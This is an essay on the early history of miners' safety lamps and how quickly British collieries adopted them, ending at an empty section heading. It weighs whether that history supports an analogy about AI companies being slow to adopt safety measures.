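# The slow adoption of safety devices in British coal mines as a precedent for AI safety

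## The pit explosions and the lamps that followed

British coal miners of the early nineteenth century worked mostly by candlelight, in air that could explode. Between 1805 and 1812, explosions killed more than two hundred of them in Northumberland and Durham alone. In the autumn of 1815, the chemist Humphry Davy and the colliery engineer George Stephenson each produced a safety lamp, built so that its flame would not ignite the gas outside it. Some people now cite the later history of these lamps as a precedent for artificial intelligence. They argue that cost, custom and incentives kept a known safety measure out of use for decades, and that the companies training the most capable AI models may behave the same way. Whether the lamps support this argument depends partly on the order of events.

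### Firedamp and the miners' lights

Firedamp is a gas, mostly methane, that coal releases. It explodes when it mixes with air in certain proportions and meets a flame. Some escapes whenever a miner breaks the coal. In *On the Fire-Damp of Coal Mines*, his first paper on the subject, Davy described how lumps of coal gave off inflammable gas when he broke them under water. Far more came from blowers, which were fissures in the rock that released streams of gas. In one mine, gas streamed from a blower for two years and nine months. Miners who broke into old workings often found them full of firedamp.

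Steam engines for pumping and winding had made deeper mines workable, as Edwards explains in *The Miners' Safety Lamp*, an article for the Pitt Rivers Museum. Deeper mines generally held more firedamp. Davy suggested that coal had formed under greater than atmospheric pressure, so it gave off gas once mining exposed it to air. Edwards cites a count of 558 deaths in major colliery incidents in Northumberland and Durham between 1786 and 1815.

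Davy measured which mixtures of firedamp and air were dangerous. One part of firedamp with three parts of air or fewer burned at a lighted taper without exploding. With six parts of air the mixture exploded with a slight whistle, with seven or eight the explosion was most violent, and with fourteen the mixture still ignited. With more air than that, a candle only burned with an enlarged flame. Davy's dangerous range was therefore about 7 to 14 per cent firedamp, close to the 5 to 15 per cent that Edwards gives. Clanny, a Sunderland physician, wrote in his 1813 paper *On the Means of Procuring a Steady Light in Coal Mines* that miners watched one another's candles for the enlarged flame, which was a useful warning. But a pick that opened a pocket of gas could make the air explosive too quickly for anyone to act on it.

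The main defence was ventilation. A furnace heated the air in one shaft, the rising air drew fresh air down another, and brick walls and wooden doors steered the current through the workings. Boys aged about seven to ten minded the doors. In *An Account of the Accident*, the clergyman John Hodgson traced the danger to interruptions in the airflow, such as a roof fall in an airway, a neglected furnace or a door left open. He did not think that depth itself made a mine's air foul.

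Miners who suspected gas could replace the candle with a steel mill, which Edwards dates to 1740. A boy turned a steel wheel against a flint, and the miner worked by the sparks. The light was poor, and producing it took a second person. Clanny wrote that steel mills had often exploded the gas, while Davy thought them much less dangerous than candles but had heard that they were not entirely safe. Davy's experiments suggested how both could be right. A common electric spark ignited a mixture of six parts air to one of firedamp, but not one of five to one. Davy inferred that the mill's sparks, too, probably ignited the gas only near the proportion that used up all the oxygen, a proportion miners had no means of detecting.

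### Killingworth and Felling

On 28 March 1806 an explosion at the West Moor pit in Killingworth, north of Newcastle, killed ten people. Stephenson, then the brakesman who worked the winding engine, was at the pit head. Smiles's admiring Victorian biography, *Lives of George and Robert Stephenson*, prints the account Stephenson gave to a House of Commons committee in 1835. Nearly all the men had come up for the day. Five had gone down again, four of them to prepare a place for a ventilation furnace, and Stephenson had lowered the fifth. Two or three minutes after that man reached the bottom, the shaft went off "like the discharge of a cannon" and blew for about a quarter of an hour, throwing out stones, timber and trusses of hay. Stephenson thought the hay, sent down earlier that day, had interfered with the ventilation.

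Men at the surface ran a rope up and down an undamaged part of the shaft so that anyone alive at the bottom could catch hold, and several came up that way. The coal had caught fire, and it set off fresh gas every two or three hours for two days. The colliery had to flood the workings. Stephenson put the owners' loss at about £20,000. He was testifying from memory twenty-nine years later, but Clanny had already printed the figure of ten dead in 1813. *Killingworth Colliery Explosion Killingworth 1806*, a page of the Northern Mine Research Society, adds that some records give nine dead, and it names eight from the burial register, the last buried on 2 September.

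Killingworth colliery exploded again on 14 September 1809. According to NMRS's *Killingworth Colliery Explosion Killingworth 1809*, the twelve men who died were beyond the reach of the blast but suffocated in the afterdamp, the unbreathable gas an explosion leaves behind. Smiles also records a fire in 1814 that suffocated several workmen.

The explosion at Felling, near Gateshead, on 25 May 1812 was much larger. Hodgson, the parish clergyman, buried most of the dead and wrote the account from which nearly all later ones derive. Felling was a new and well-equipped mine. Its owners had exhausted an upper seam in January 1811 and were fully working the lower one by that May, through shafts 204 and 232 yards deep. The workmen considered the mine a model for the purity of its air, and its only earlier accident had slightly burned two or three men.

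The pit exploded at about half past eleven in the morning, killing 92 of the 122 people below. The dead included seventeen trappers, or door-keepers, nearly all of them boys; the youngest in Hodgson's list were eight. At a quarter past twelve, nine men went down to look for survivors, using steel mills for light because candles would have lit any firedamp. The sparks fell into the foul air "like dark drops of blood" and soon gave no light. A second explosion came while four of the party were still in the pit or the shaft. The mine was on fire, and the managers proposed sealing both shafts to smother it. A crowd of relatives responded with cries of murder, but the managers sealed the shafts. Searchers entered the workings in July and kept finding bodies until 19 September, but they never found the last one.

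Hodgson declined to name a cause because, he said, the explosion had left no evidence of where it began. The obvious possibility is a naked light, meaning a candle or lamp with an open flame, but nobody showed that one caused the explosion.

After 117 days without candles the colliery went back to work, and on 24 December 1813 it exploded again. Holmes, in *A treatise on the coal mines of Durham and Northumberland* (1816), counted twenty-three dead; Smiles gives twenty-two. This time there was a suspected source, a lamp burning at the underground crane. NMRS's *Felling Colliery Explosion Jarrow 1813* lists among the victims William Haswell, the overman who had carried a steel mill into the pit after the first disaster, and Robert Stoves, a deputy who had survived it. Holmes concluded that ventilation could not be enough, since the mine reputedly had the best in the district.

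### The search for a safe light

Clanny had reached that conclusion before the second Felling explosion and had tried to isolate the flame. His lamp, which he described to the Royal Society in May 1813, was a sealed metal case with a thick glass window. Bellows pushed air from the mine through a layer of water below the candle, and the spent air left through another layer of water above it. If the incoming air was explosive, only the small amount inside the case could burn, because the water cut it off from the rest. According to *Sir Humphry Davy and the coal miners of the world*, a commentary on Davy's papers (Thomas, 2015), the lamp worked when Clanny and friends tried it in a gassy part of a colliery. But somebody had to carry it and keep pumping the bellows. Two years later Davy believed no colliery had yet used it.

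The Felling explosion also led to the founding of a society for preventing accidents in coal mines, in the autumn of 1813. James Wilkinson, a London lawyer who happened to be in the area, prompted its founding after seeing the length of the funeral procession. *Safety Underground* (James, 2015), a lecture on the lamps, recounts that the Sunderland Society, as it was known, meant to raise money for prizes for new methods of lighting and ventilation but never did. In its first report, early in 1814, the Society looked to scientific men for "a cheap and effectual remedy". Wilkinson called on Davy at the Royal Institution in London, but Davy was travelling on the Continent, and a letter Wilkinson then sent came back for lack of postage. The Society did not resolve to try again until July 1815. This delayed the search for a device, rather than the use of one, by more than a year.

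Davy visited the Newcastle collieries that August, where John Buddle showed him how much light the work required. Buddle was a leading viewer, an engineer who managed a colliery's underground workings for the coal owner (the person or company that ran it for profit). Davy left convinced that science could add nothing more to ventilation and that only a safe lamp could prevent accidents. In the laboratory he tried phosphorescent substances and electric light in closed vessels, without success. In the week of 9 October, he and his assistant Michael Faraday began experimenting intensively on the gas.

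### How narrow tubes and wire gauze stop a flame

Those experiments showed that firedamp is hard to light. Iron at the lowest visible heat ignited hydrogen, but even at ordinary white heat it did not ignite an explosive mixture of firedamp and air. A flame did ignite the mixture, but because this took so much heat, anything that cooled a flame enough might stop it from spreading.

Davy next timed an explosion of coal gas and air in a tube a quarter of an inch wide and a foot long. The flame took more than a second to travel from end to end. He could not make the mixture explode at all in a glass tube a seventh of an inch wide, even though coal gas lights more readily than firedamp. Metal tubes stopped flame better than glass tubes of the same width.

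Davy's explanation was that narrow tubes stop a flame by cooling the burning gas. A flame advances because burning gas heats the gas next to it until it ignites. In a narrow tube the burning gas lies close to the wall and loses heat to it, and metal carries the heat away faster than glass. If the burning gas cools below the ignition point before it has lit the gas next to it, the flame dies. Narrower tubes cool the gas more because they have more wall for each unit of volume. A round tube of diameter *d* has a wall area of 4/*d* per unit of volume, so a quarter-inch tube has 16 square inches of wall per cubic inch of gas and a seventh-inch tube has 28.

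The length of the passage also matters, because the flame must stay in contact with the wall long enough to cool. Davy connected a glass vessel of explosive gas to a bladder of the same gas, ignited the gas in the vessel with an electric discharge and watched whether the bladder exploded too. Twelve metal tubes, each a seventh of an inch wide and two and a half inches long, stopped the explosion. When he shortened them to one inch, it passed through. The narrower the passage, the shorter it could safely be. Wire gauze applies this principle, since each opening is in effect a very narrow and very short metal tube. A piece of gauze with openings of 1/120 of an inch stopped the explosion, although it was only half a square inch in area.

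Davy's first lanterns, described to the Royal Society on 9 November 1815, admitted air through small tubes or channels at the base. When firedamp entered, the flame swelled, used up the limited oxygen and went out, which was the miner's signal to leave. The gauze came soon after. James notes that Davy and Faraday kept working after the November reading and that the paper never appeared in the form the Society heard. At the end of December Davy wrote to Hodgson that he could now confine flame "like a bird in a cage".

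The cage was a cylinder of gauze around the whole flame. In *An Account of an Invention for Giving Light in Explosive Mixtures*, read on 11 January 1816, Davy reported that explosive gas passed in through the mesh and burned inside without lighting the gas outside, even when the wire glowed red. This follows from the earlier finding that red-hot iron does not ignite firedamp. The lamp's purpose also changed, because it kept giving light in explosive air, where the first lanterns had gone out and the miner had to leave.

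A lamp's safety depended on its mesh. In *On the Safety Lamp for Preventing Explosions in Mines*, which collected his results, Davy described gauzes that failed as well as ones that worked. The table combines these with the two gauzes in the January paper.

| Openings per square inch | Wire | What happened in explosive gas |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Brass, 1/50 inch | Held while cool; exploded once the top grew hot, or with a quick sideways movement |
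| 196 | Brass, 1/50 inch | Held until the gauze was strongly red hot |
| 240 | Iron, 1/40 inch | Held until the top was strongly red hot |
| 576 | Iron, 1/50 inch | Appeared safe throughout |
| 625 | 1/70 inch | Safe, with a brilliant light |
| 6,400 | 1/250 inch | Safe even in hydrogen and oxygen, with the wire intensely red hot |

Coarser gauze gave more light, which was a reason to use gauze near the coarse end of the safe range. The lamp in common use had 676 openings to the square inch, according to a notice to miners that NMRS reproduces. These trials did not establish how the gauze would behave in a fast current of air, where it proved weakest.

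Hodgson and others successfully tested the gauze lamp in Hebburn colliery on 9 January 1816. Davy reckoned the cages would cost a few pence each.

### Stephenson's lamp

Stephenson, by now enginewright at Killingworth, had seen underground that when he held lighted candles upwind of a burning blower, the burnt air from the candles put the blower out. He reasoned that a tall chimney would keep burnt air above a lamp's flame, so that no explosion could travel up, and would draw in fresh air from below too quickly for an explosion to travel down. In August 1815 he asked Nicholas Wood, the head viewer, to draw such a lamp.

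A Newcastle tinsmith delivered Stephenson's lamp on 21 October, and Stephenson took it down the pit the same night. Smiles bases his account of the trial on the recollections of Stephenson's son and on evidence that witnesses gave in 1817. The party boarded off part of the gallery around a blower, a crack that released gas, so that the gas would build up. John Moodie, who knew firedamp best, went in and reported that a candle would certainly ignite the gas. Stephenson then walked in alone with the lamp lit and held it to the blower. The flame grew, flickered and went out, and the gas did not explode.

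This first lamp took in air through a single tube with a slide to adjust the supply. It burned badly, so the second, which Stephenson tried on 4 November, had three smaller tubes. The third, tried on 30 November, replaced the tubes with plates pierced by small holes. Between trials he experimented at home with borrowed apparatus. He found that in a tube four-tenths of an inch wide, the gas had to flow upwards at nine inches a second to keep the flame from coming down.

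Stephenson's finished lamp, which miners called the Geordie, enclosed the flame in glass instead of the gauze Davy used. Air entered through the pierced plates and left through a perforated metal cap. The lamp went out in explosive air, as Davy's first lanterns had, whereas his gauze lamp filled with burning gas. Even Smiles concedes that Stephenson's theory of burnt air and draught was wrong. But by the measurements Thomas gives, the air holes were at most about a twelfth of an inch across, well below the seventh of an inch at which Davy's tubes stopped a flame, so the lamp probably owed much of its safety to the cooling that Davy had explained.

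Supporters of Davy and Stephenson argued for years over who had invented the safety lamp first. Smiles argues that Stephenson proved a lamp on the right principle before Davy had told anyone of his. Davy objected that Stephenson's apertures were far too large to be safe. James considers the two inventions almost certainly independent. Davy did not patent his lamp. He said that he had never thought of doing so and wished only to serve humanity, but James adds that he also feared a challenge from Stephenson. Stephenson took out no patent either, so coal owners were free to copy both designs.

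The explosions of 1806, 1809, 1812 and 1813 came before Davy's and Stephenson's lamps existed, so they explain why people wanted a safety lamp but cannot show that anyone was slow to use one. Clanny's lamp is a partial exception, since he had described it seven months before the second Felling explosion, but it needed a boy to work the bellows and was hardly ready for use throughout a pit. On 9 November 1815, the day of Davy's first paper, a blast at Killingworth killed a boy at the spot where Stephenson had tried his first lamp nineteen days earlier. Stephenson said the lamp would have saved the boy, though he was still altering the design between trials. Any delay in adoption must be counted from the beginning of 1816 at the earliest, and by 1 June of that year Buddle was writing to Davy that the gauze lamp was in general use in all the gassy collieries under his direction.

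## What the comparison with AI claims

Buddle's letter reports general use of the safety lamp less than five months after Davy described the gauze lamp, which makes it hard to cite the lamp as a case of neglect. Any long delay must have occurred in other pits, with later lamps or with other precautions. Whether such a delay would tell us anything about AI depends on what the comparison claims, and nobody appears to have published an argument from miners' lamps to AI safety.

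Several writers have made arguments similar to the coal-mine comparison. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes the general claim that safety norms and practices for new technologies have often taken many decades to mature. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law-review note, compares a Californian AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 with early laws on steamboats, food and motor vehicles. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on Ralph Nader's campaign for safer cars. *Notes on risk compensation* uses driving, stock-car racing and aviation to examine whether safety work might encourage AI companies to build more dangerous systems. The argument from miners' safety lamps below is a reconstruction.

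### The argument in five premises

1. An effective safety device was available to British collieries.
2. The collieries adopted it late.
3. Cost, custom and incentives caused the delay.
4. The same causes act on AI developers, the companies that train and release the most capable general-purpose models.
5. No difference between the two cases cancels those causes.

The conclusion is that AI developers will take up available safety measures late unless something changes.

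Historians could settle the first three premises without knowing anything about AI. If any of the five premises is false, the history of the lamps would no longer support the conclusion. The conclusion may still be true, because developers could be slow for other reasons.

The conclusion covers only measures that already work, not unsolved research problems. The change in "unless something changes" must be in one of the causes in premise 3, such as a fall in the price of the measure or a law that makes it expensive to go without. Otherwise, any case of prompt adoption could be counted as proof that something had changed, and no evidence could count against the conclusion.

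### What counts as delay

Premises 1 and 2 can look true or false depending on how loosely one uses four words. A measure is *known* once the people who decide whether to use it can find out what it is and see evidence that it reduces the danger. It is *available* once they can get enough of it at a price they can afford, and it works in the conditions of the job without stopping work. They have *adopted* it when they use it regularly wherever the hazard exists. Buying, testing or promising it is not enough. A pit that keeps using candles does not count as a failure to adopt if it has no firedamp.

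*Delay* is the time without adoption beyond what testing, manufacture and training required:

delay = (date of adoption − date when the measure was both known and available) − time needed to prepare

If a colliery could have ordered lamps in January, needed four months to obtain them and train its men, and began using them in December, it was seven months late. The table applies the definitions to four cases.

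| Case | Known | Available | Adopted | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clanny's lamp, 1813 | Yes | No: someone had to carry it and pump the bellows | No | None |
| Davy's lamp in still air, 1816 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in Buddle's gassy collieries | Little or none there |
| Davy's lamp in a fast current, decades later | Yes, as a lamp; its weakness became known later | Not as an effective device | In regular use, but without the protection | Runs from when owners knew of the weakness and could get a better lamp |
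| A lamp that a miner opens for more light | Yes | Yes, if he could work by its light | No, although the owner had supplied it | Yes, for as long as the habit lasts |

A carelessly chosen starting date can easily make collieries look neglectful. For example, counting the delay in adopting safety lamps from Clanny's May 1813 lamp paper includes more than two and a half years in which collieries had no practical lamp to adopt.

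Counting Davy lamps would overstate how well a pit with a fast air current was protected, because the current could carry the flame out through the gauze. The relevant safety device in such a pit is a later lamp that could withstand the current, so the owner's long use of the Davy lamp is part of the delay.

The opened lamp is harder to classify. With the gauze off, the miner has a naked light, so the lamp the owner bought does not protect him. If he could not cut coal by the closed lamp, it was not fully available to him, and his case starts to resemble Clanny's. If he could cut coal by it, only more slowly, the lamp was available and he had a motive not to use it.

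The distinction between promising a safety measure and adopting it also applies to AI. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Publishing a framework counts as a promise, and adoption begins when the developer regularly runs the tests and acts on the results.

### Slow spread without neglect

Even a useful device with no serious defects rarely reaches everyone at once. The American sociologist Everett Rogers collected research on this in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). One of its best-known cases is hybrid seed corn, which took more than a decade to reach nearly all the farmers in two Iowa communities even though it improved their harvests. The share of people using an innovation typically follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then slowly again as few people remain to adopt it.

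Rogers called the first 2.5 per cent of adopters innovators and the last 16 per cent laggards. He set these boundaries by distance from the average date of adoption, so every innovation that spreads to a whole population has laggards by definition. Finding laggards among coal owners would therefore prove nothing about the owners' character.

A simple model shows how long the process can take with no reluctance at all. Suppose every owner adopts the lamp on learning of it from somebody who already uses it. If *F* is the share of owners using it, new adoptions depend on meetings between users and non-users:

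d*F*/d*t* = *kF*(1 − *F*)

The constant *k* measures how fast news of the lamp spreads. With *k* at 0.5 a year, the share of owners using the lamp takes almost five years to climb from 1 to 10 per cent and nearly nine more to reach 90 per cent. Half the owners in this model go without the lamp for more than nine years, yet none of them delays in the sense defined above, because they adopt it as soon as they learn of it. An owner whose pit could explode could fairly be faulted for not looking for a remedy, but failing to inquire is a separate charge from delay and needs its own evidence.

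Threshold models assume instead that people adopt once enough others have. The sociologist Mark Granovetter set out the best-known version in 1978. In a group of a hundred coal owners, one might use the lamp whatever the others do, a second once one other owner uses it, a third once two do, and so on up to ninety-nine. The first adopts, which persuades the second, and eventually all hundred have lamps. If the second owner waits for two users instead of one, the first adopts and nobody follows. Two groups with almost identical attitudes to safety can therefore end up with very different levels of adoption.

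In other threshold models, owners respond to their own costs and benefits. Those with the gassiest pits gain most from a lamp and buy first, and others follow as the price falls or their workings go deeper. This too can produce an S-shaped adoption curve if most pits are moderately dangerous and few are at either extreme. Rogers identified a further obstacle for safety devices in particular, which is that users find it hard to see that a preventive measure has worked, because its benefit is an event that does not happen. This would slow even a well-meaning owner who could easily afford the lamp.

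The shape of the curve cannot show which of these processes produced it. Premise 2 therefore needs evidence that particular owners had seen a suitable lamp work, could get one, and still sent men into gas without it. Premise 3 needs evidence of why they did so.

### When one case is evidence about another

Even if historians establish all of this for coal, the step from coal to AI is an argument by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) reviews philosophers' theories of what such arguments require, including one published in 1966 by Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science. Hesse distinguished horizontal relations, which are similarities between the two cases, from vertical relations, which hold within one case. The fact that coal owners and AI developers both run businesses for profit is a horizontal relation. A link between the price of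 lamps and when owners bought them would be a vertical one.

Hesse required that the cases share observable properties, that the vertical relations be causal, and that no one has shown the essential properties and causes of the first case to be missing from the second. The philosopher Paul Bartha later emphasized the vertical relations. He required a clear connection, within the first case, between the shared features and the outcome. He also required reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the second case, with no critical difference between the cases. Premise 3 of the lamp argument states the connection, and premises 4 and 5 apply it to AI.

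A long list of similarities is not enough to support the conclusion of an analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Peter Achinstein, in which "has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. The fact that swans of the same colour gather in groups is still no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

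The comparison requires similar causes as well as similar outcomes. Suppose a coal owner delayed adopting a safety lamp for three years to save money, and an AI developer takes three years to adopt a test for dangerous abilities because it is waiting for a version that works. The owner's delay would not help explain the developer's.

Some similarities even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, and Mars today is also frozen, but cold hinders life, so this similarity is no reason to expect microbes on Mars. Fear of a ruinous accident may be a similarity of this kind between coal and AI. The Killingworth explosion of 1806 cost the mine's owners heavily, and an AI developer may also fear a disaster that destroys its business. If that fear has any effect, it should make both mine owners and AI developers adopt safety measures sooner.

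Hesse's causal requirement is arguably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and predicted that metal points would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause connecting those properties with attraction to points, but he had a strong correlation, and he proposed an experiment to check the prediction. The history of one device in one industry provides no such correlation, so the lamp argument does need to identify causal connections.

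A difference between mine safety devices and AI safety measures matters to the comparison if it affects the causes of slow adoption. A lamp is made of metal and an AI safety measure may be software, which is irrelevant in itself but matters if it changes the cost. A colliery had to buy many lamps, while a developer can copy a program for almost nothing, although running it may still be expensive.

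### Choosing a precedent because it fits

Arguments from historical precedent often infer a general rule from one case and apply it to another, a form of reasoning Aristotle described. In his example, Thebes's war against its neighbour Phocis was an evil for Thebes, so war against neighbours is an evil, so Athens should not fight its neighbour Thebes. For the safety lamps, the rule would be something like "companies put off safety measures when they bear the cost and other people get most of the benefit". One example is weak support for such a broad rule, and weaker still if someone chose the example because it fitted the rule.

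How a case is chosen greatly affects what it can show about how common long delays are. Suppose, for illustration, that only one in ten past safety measures met a long delay. Someone who looked through thirty independent cases would still have about a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of finding at least one long delay. If nine in ten met a long delay, the search would almost always succeed. Finding a delayed case this way therefore gives hardly any information about whether long delays are rare or normal. A single case drawn at random would give much more, since it would be nine times as likely to show a long delay in the second situation as in the first.

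Real precedents point in different directions. *Late Lessons, Jensen Huang and AI* (Maynard, 2026) considers the debate about AI alongside more than thirty case histories from two European Environment Agency reports. The cases include early warnings that people missed, warnings they heeded and warnings that proved overblown. The editors also chose which cases to include, but readers can at least compare the technologies that went badly with those that did not.

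*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* includes precedents for both sides of the same disagreement. The United States began inspecting steamboats under a law of 1838 but did not create a central inspection service until 1871, after explosions had killed many hundreds of passengers. The article also covers Britain's Red Flag Laws for early motor vehicles, which it describes as doing unintended harm. Someone who chose the steamboats as a precedent would worry about acting too weakly, while someone who chose the Red Flag Laws would worry about acting clumsily. Even the steamboats only partly match the lamps. The article attributes the steamboat problems to vague standards and uneven local enforcement as well as owners' pursuit of profit, so some of them arose after Congress had intervened.

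A precedent can be useful without supporting a forecast. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work that compares AI with nuclear technology, finds that researchers also use the comparison to draw cautionary lessons and to widen the range of policies they consider. Neither use requires the two technologies to be identical. Philosophers similarly distinguish between showing that an idea deserves investigation and showing that it is probable. If the comparison's first three premises hold, the history of the lamps could show that it is worth investigating whether cost, custom and incentives delay AI safety measures. Showing that developers will probably be late in adopting these measures would require direct evidence about the developers, and other precedents chosen before anyone looked at how they turned out.

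## How quickly British collieries took up the lamps

In Northumberland and Durham, the coalfield with the most firedamp, the gassy collieries under one leading viewer were using the safety lamp every day within two months of its arrival. The claim that British collieries took decades to adopt the lamp is wrong about that coalfield, but it has more support elsewhere. In 1835, almost twenty years after the lamp arrived, a parliamentary committee knew of mines still lit by ordinary means and thought their owners ought to enforce the use of safety lamps. For most districts, the evidence is too thin to show how many such mines there were.

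### The north-east

The mining historian Robert Galloway traced the lamp's first weeks in *Annals of Coal Mining* (1898). The first gauze lamps reached the north on 8 January 1816, the day before the successful trial at Hebburn. On 17 January Hodgson, Buddle and Matthias Dunn of Hebburn colliery went back for a harder test and carried the lamps into a dangerous working place, where a pitman was working alone by the light of a steel mill. He mistook the lamp for a candle and threatened to put his pick into the man carrying it towards him.

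Buddle wrote to Davy on 1 June that he had used the lamp daily in explosive mixtures for more than three months. Regular use must therefore have begun by the end of February, about seven weeks after the lamps arrived. Making the lamps and training the men would have taken much of that time, so these collieries began using them with little or no delay. Buddle added that the colliers had adopted the lamps "with the greatest eagerness".

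This letter is a testimonial that Davy chose for his own book, and Buddle had helped him from the start, but other evidence supports it. A deputation of northern coal owners thanked Davy for the lamp as early as March 1816. A visitor whose account appeared in January 1817 had seen some hundreds of miners near Newcastle with the lamps, which they called Davys. In a later paper that Davy also printed, Buddle reported that the lamps had been used extensively for ten months, several hundred of them each day, and had caused no accident by fire.

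Buddle's collieries also had a system for managing the lamps, which they would not have needed if they had only bought a few to try. Each had a lamp keeper with a cabin in a secure part of the mine, as near the workings as possible. The keeper examined every lamp before handing it out and set aside any with damaged gauze. For the rest of the day, according to the paper in Davy's book, he walked among the workmen with spares to replace lamps that had gone out.

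The lamp also gave owners access to more coal. Walker colliery had closed in 1811, after men had taken all the coal they could get by the light of candles and steel mills. It reopened with Davy lamps in 1817 according to the *Annals*, or in 1818 according to Galloway's earlier *A History of Coal Mining in Great Britain* (1882). Owners recovered parts of Wallsend, Hebburn, Jarrow and several other collieries in the same way. The speed of adoption in the north-east is therefore poor evidence of how quickly owners would have taken up a device that only saved lives.

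Boyd wrote in *Coal Mines Inspection* (1879), a history of mining legislation, that safety lamps came into general use in the "fiery", or gassy, collieries of the north very shortly after their invention. This did not mean that every miner had one. Galloway wrote that for a long time the lamps were used mainly in the most dangerous parts of those mines. Buddle counted several hundred lamps in the collieries he inspected, whereas nearly 20,000 pitmen gathered on Newcastle Town Moor during a wage dispute fifteen years later, in 1831. The comparison is rough because of that gap and because Buddle counted only the collieries he inspected, but a few hundred lamps could have lit only a small part of the coalfield.

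### Whitehaven and North Wales

Whitehaven, on the Cumberland coast, had some of the gassiest mines outside the north-east. Its collieries began using the lamp in February 1816, about as early as Buddle's did, but they used it more selectively. A Mr Peile of the colliery office told Davy in July that the collieries used it mainly in leading workings and trial drifts, which miners drove ahead of the main workings. He explained that the rest of the mine was well ventilated.

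Two of these drifts were in an unusually gassy pit, where the men had previously worked by the light of steel mills. In May a large discharge of firedamp burst from the floor while the ventilation was obstructed, and the air became explosive almost throughout. The lamps kept giving light without igniting it. Whitehaven had put its lamps where it expected gas, and on that occasion the gas came there. Men elsewhere in the mine still depended on the ventilation for their safety.

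In June 1816 an explosion at Plas Issa, a colliery in North Wales, badly burned several men, and the manager, Morris, asked for safety lamps to be sent at once. They came without accurate instructions. In a letter that Davy printed, Morris wrote that the colliers treated the lamps with "silent contempt" until he read them an account of some experiments, probably from the *Edinburgh Review*. Many still doubted the lamps, and he had to give strict orders before the men would go down. Their wives gathered at the pit and protested so loudly that he had difficulty keeping them back.

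The men met gas almost immediately and would have retreated if they could. Instead they let it burn inside the lamps, moved forward until they met more, and went through the whole mine this way. They did the same the next day before starting work, and Morris told Davy that the colliery kept up this routine for some weeks. His letter is dated 27 January 1817, but the trial probably took place in 1816, in June according to Galloway.

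*The Davy Lamp* (1999), an appendix to a history of the Gresford colliery disaster, suggests that Morris had not fully understood how the lamp worked, because he wrote that it destroyed the firedamp. The lamp does consume gas by burning it inside the gauze, and Davy presented Morris's letter as an example of the lamp clearing a colliery for a considerable time. But the lamp's main purpose was to let men work safely where gas remained. Morris did not say what light his men used once they had cleared the gas, so Plas Issa may have adopted the lamp to make the pit safe for candles.

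The colliers' contempt was also short-lived. They had been given an unfamiliar lamp with no evidence that it worked, and by Morris's account a successful descent astonished everyone in the neighbourhood who knew about mining. The episode shows how much the lamp's reception depended on a convincing demonstration, but not how long Welsh collieries in general went without lamps.

### Lamps and candles in the same pit

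Many pits that had safety lamps also used naked lights. They usually divided the workings, with lamps where officials expected gas and candles elsewhere. The Charles pit at Lumley, in Durham, did this in 1827. On 20 July an explosion that started in the part where the men used candles burned nine men, one of whom died. At Benwell, near Newcastle, an explosion in October 1826 killed two young men. Contemporaries blamed a candle that someone had carried into a part of the mine where he had been told not to take it.

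This kind of division worked only if the gas stayed where the officials expected it. Buddle told a House of Lords committee in 1829 that he had known a pit to go from perfect safety to the point of explosion within a few minutes, when gas rushed out of fissures in the rock. When that happened, lamps in one district did not protect men working with candles in the next.

Even Buddle's own collieries probably kept some naked lights in dangerous places. The Bensham seam at Wallsend was so gassy that a candle held against the coal lit jets of gas from many cracks. It exploded on 23 October 1821, killing 52 of the 56 people in the pit. Buddle believed that the overman, the official in charge underground, had relied too much on his own judgement and was late in giving the usual alarm, "Put out the lows", meaning the lights. A later report blamed a furnaceman who had left the ventilating furnace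 to attend a feast. Whichever account is right, the alarm suggests that the men were using naked lights in a seam known to be gassy, more than five years after Buddle had written that the lamps were in general use.

The steel mill also stayed in use alongside the lamp. At Hebburn in October 1825, men were using a steel mill while their Davy lamps cooled. Its sparks ignited the gas, and four men suffocated in the afterdamp.

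Some collieries may have used lamps only to test for gas. Firedamp changes the flame of a safety lamp, so an official could check the workings with one before the shift, and men with candles could follow if he found no gas. Buddle's officials surveyed and inspected the gassy parts of his mines by lamp. Boyd wrote that the fireman of the 1870s, whose job was to look for gas, used a safety lamp. Two centuries earlier, his forerunner at a Welsh colliery had crawled forward with burning candles on a pole. Testing by lamp was much safer for the fireman, but it did not protect the men at the coal face from gas that arrived after he left. A pit that used lamps only for testing had adopted them as gas detectors while still lighting the work with candles. It is unknown how many pits did this.

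Some miners who had safety lamps opened them. At Harraton, in Durham, on 30 June 1817, the overman showed two hewers that the air about twelve yards from their working place was explosive and warned them not to expose a flame. One of them, Moody, complained that he could not see by the Davy lamp and began to unscrew the gauze. His companion objected, then gave up arguing and left, and on the way out he asked the overman to go in to Moody at once. A few minutes later an explosion killed 38 men and boys. Searchers found the overman's body about forty yards from Moody's.

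Buddle, who saw the explosion from the surface, told this story to two parliamentary committees as an example of one man's wilfulness. Davy wrote that Buddle blamed careless workmen for every accident since the lamp's discovery. In this case the surviving companion could confirm the quarrel over the lamp. But the same evidence shows that the colliery had men working within yards of air that its officials knew was explosive. Moody's complaint about the light also suggests that not all colliers were as eager for the lamp as Buddle had reported a year earlier.

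Opened lamps remained a problem for decades. A leaflet of about 1840, reprinted as NMRS's *A Few Words on the Nature and Utility*, told colliers in the Oldham district of Lancashire never to open a lamp underground to give a workmate a light or to smoke a pipe, and never to enter the workings in the morning without one. Its writer had often watched colliers at work and thought them indifferent to these precautions. Later in the century, mine inspectors in North Wales frequently blamed accidents on breaches of the rules about lamps. *The Davy Lamp* describes one explosion from their reports, which killed a miner at Gardden Lodge colliery, near Ruabon, in 1862.

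An inspector's report that blamed a breach of the lamp rules is good evidence that the pit had lamps and rules for them, even if he was wrong about the cause. By the 1860s, at least some North Wales collieries had therefore moved beyond Morris's improvised trial, and inspectors were complaining about how men used the lamps.

### Felling after the lamp

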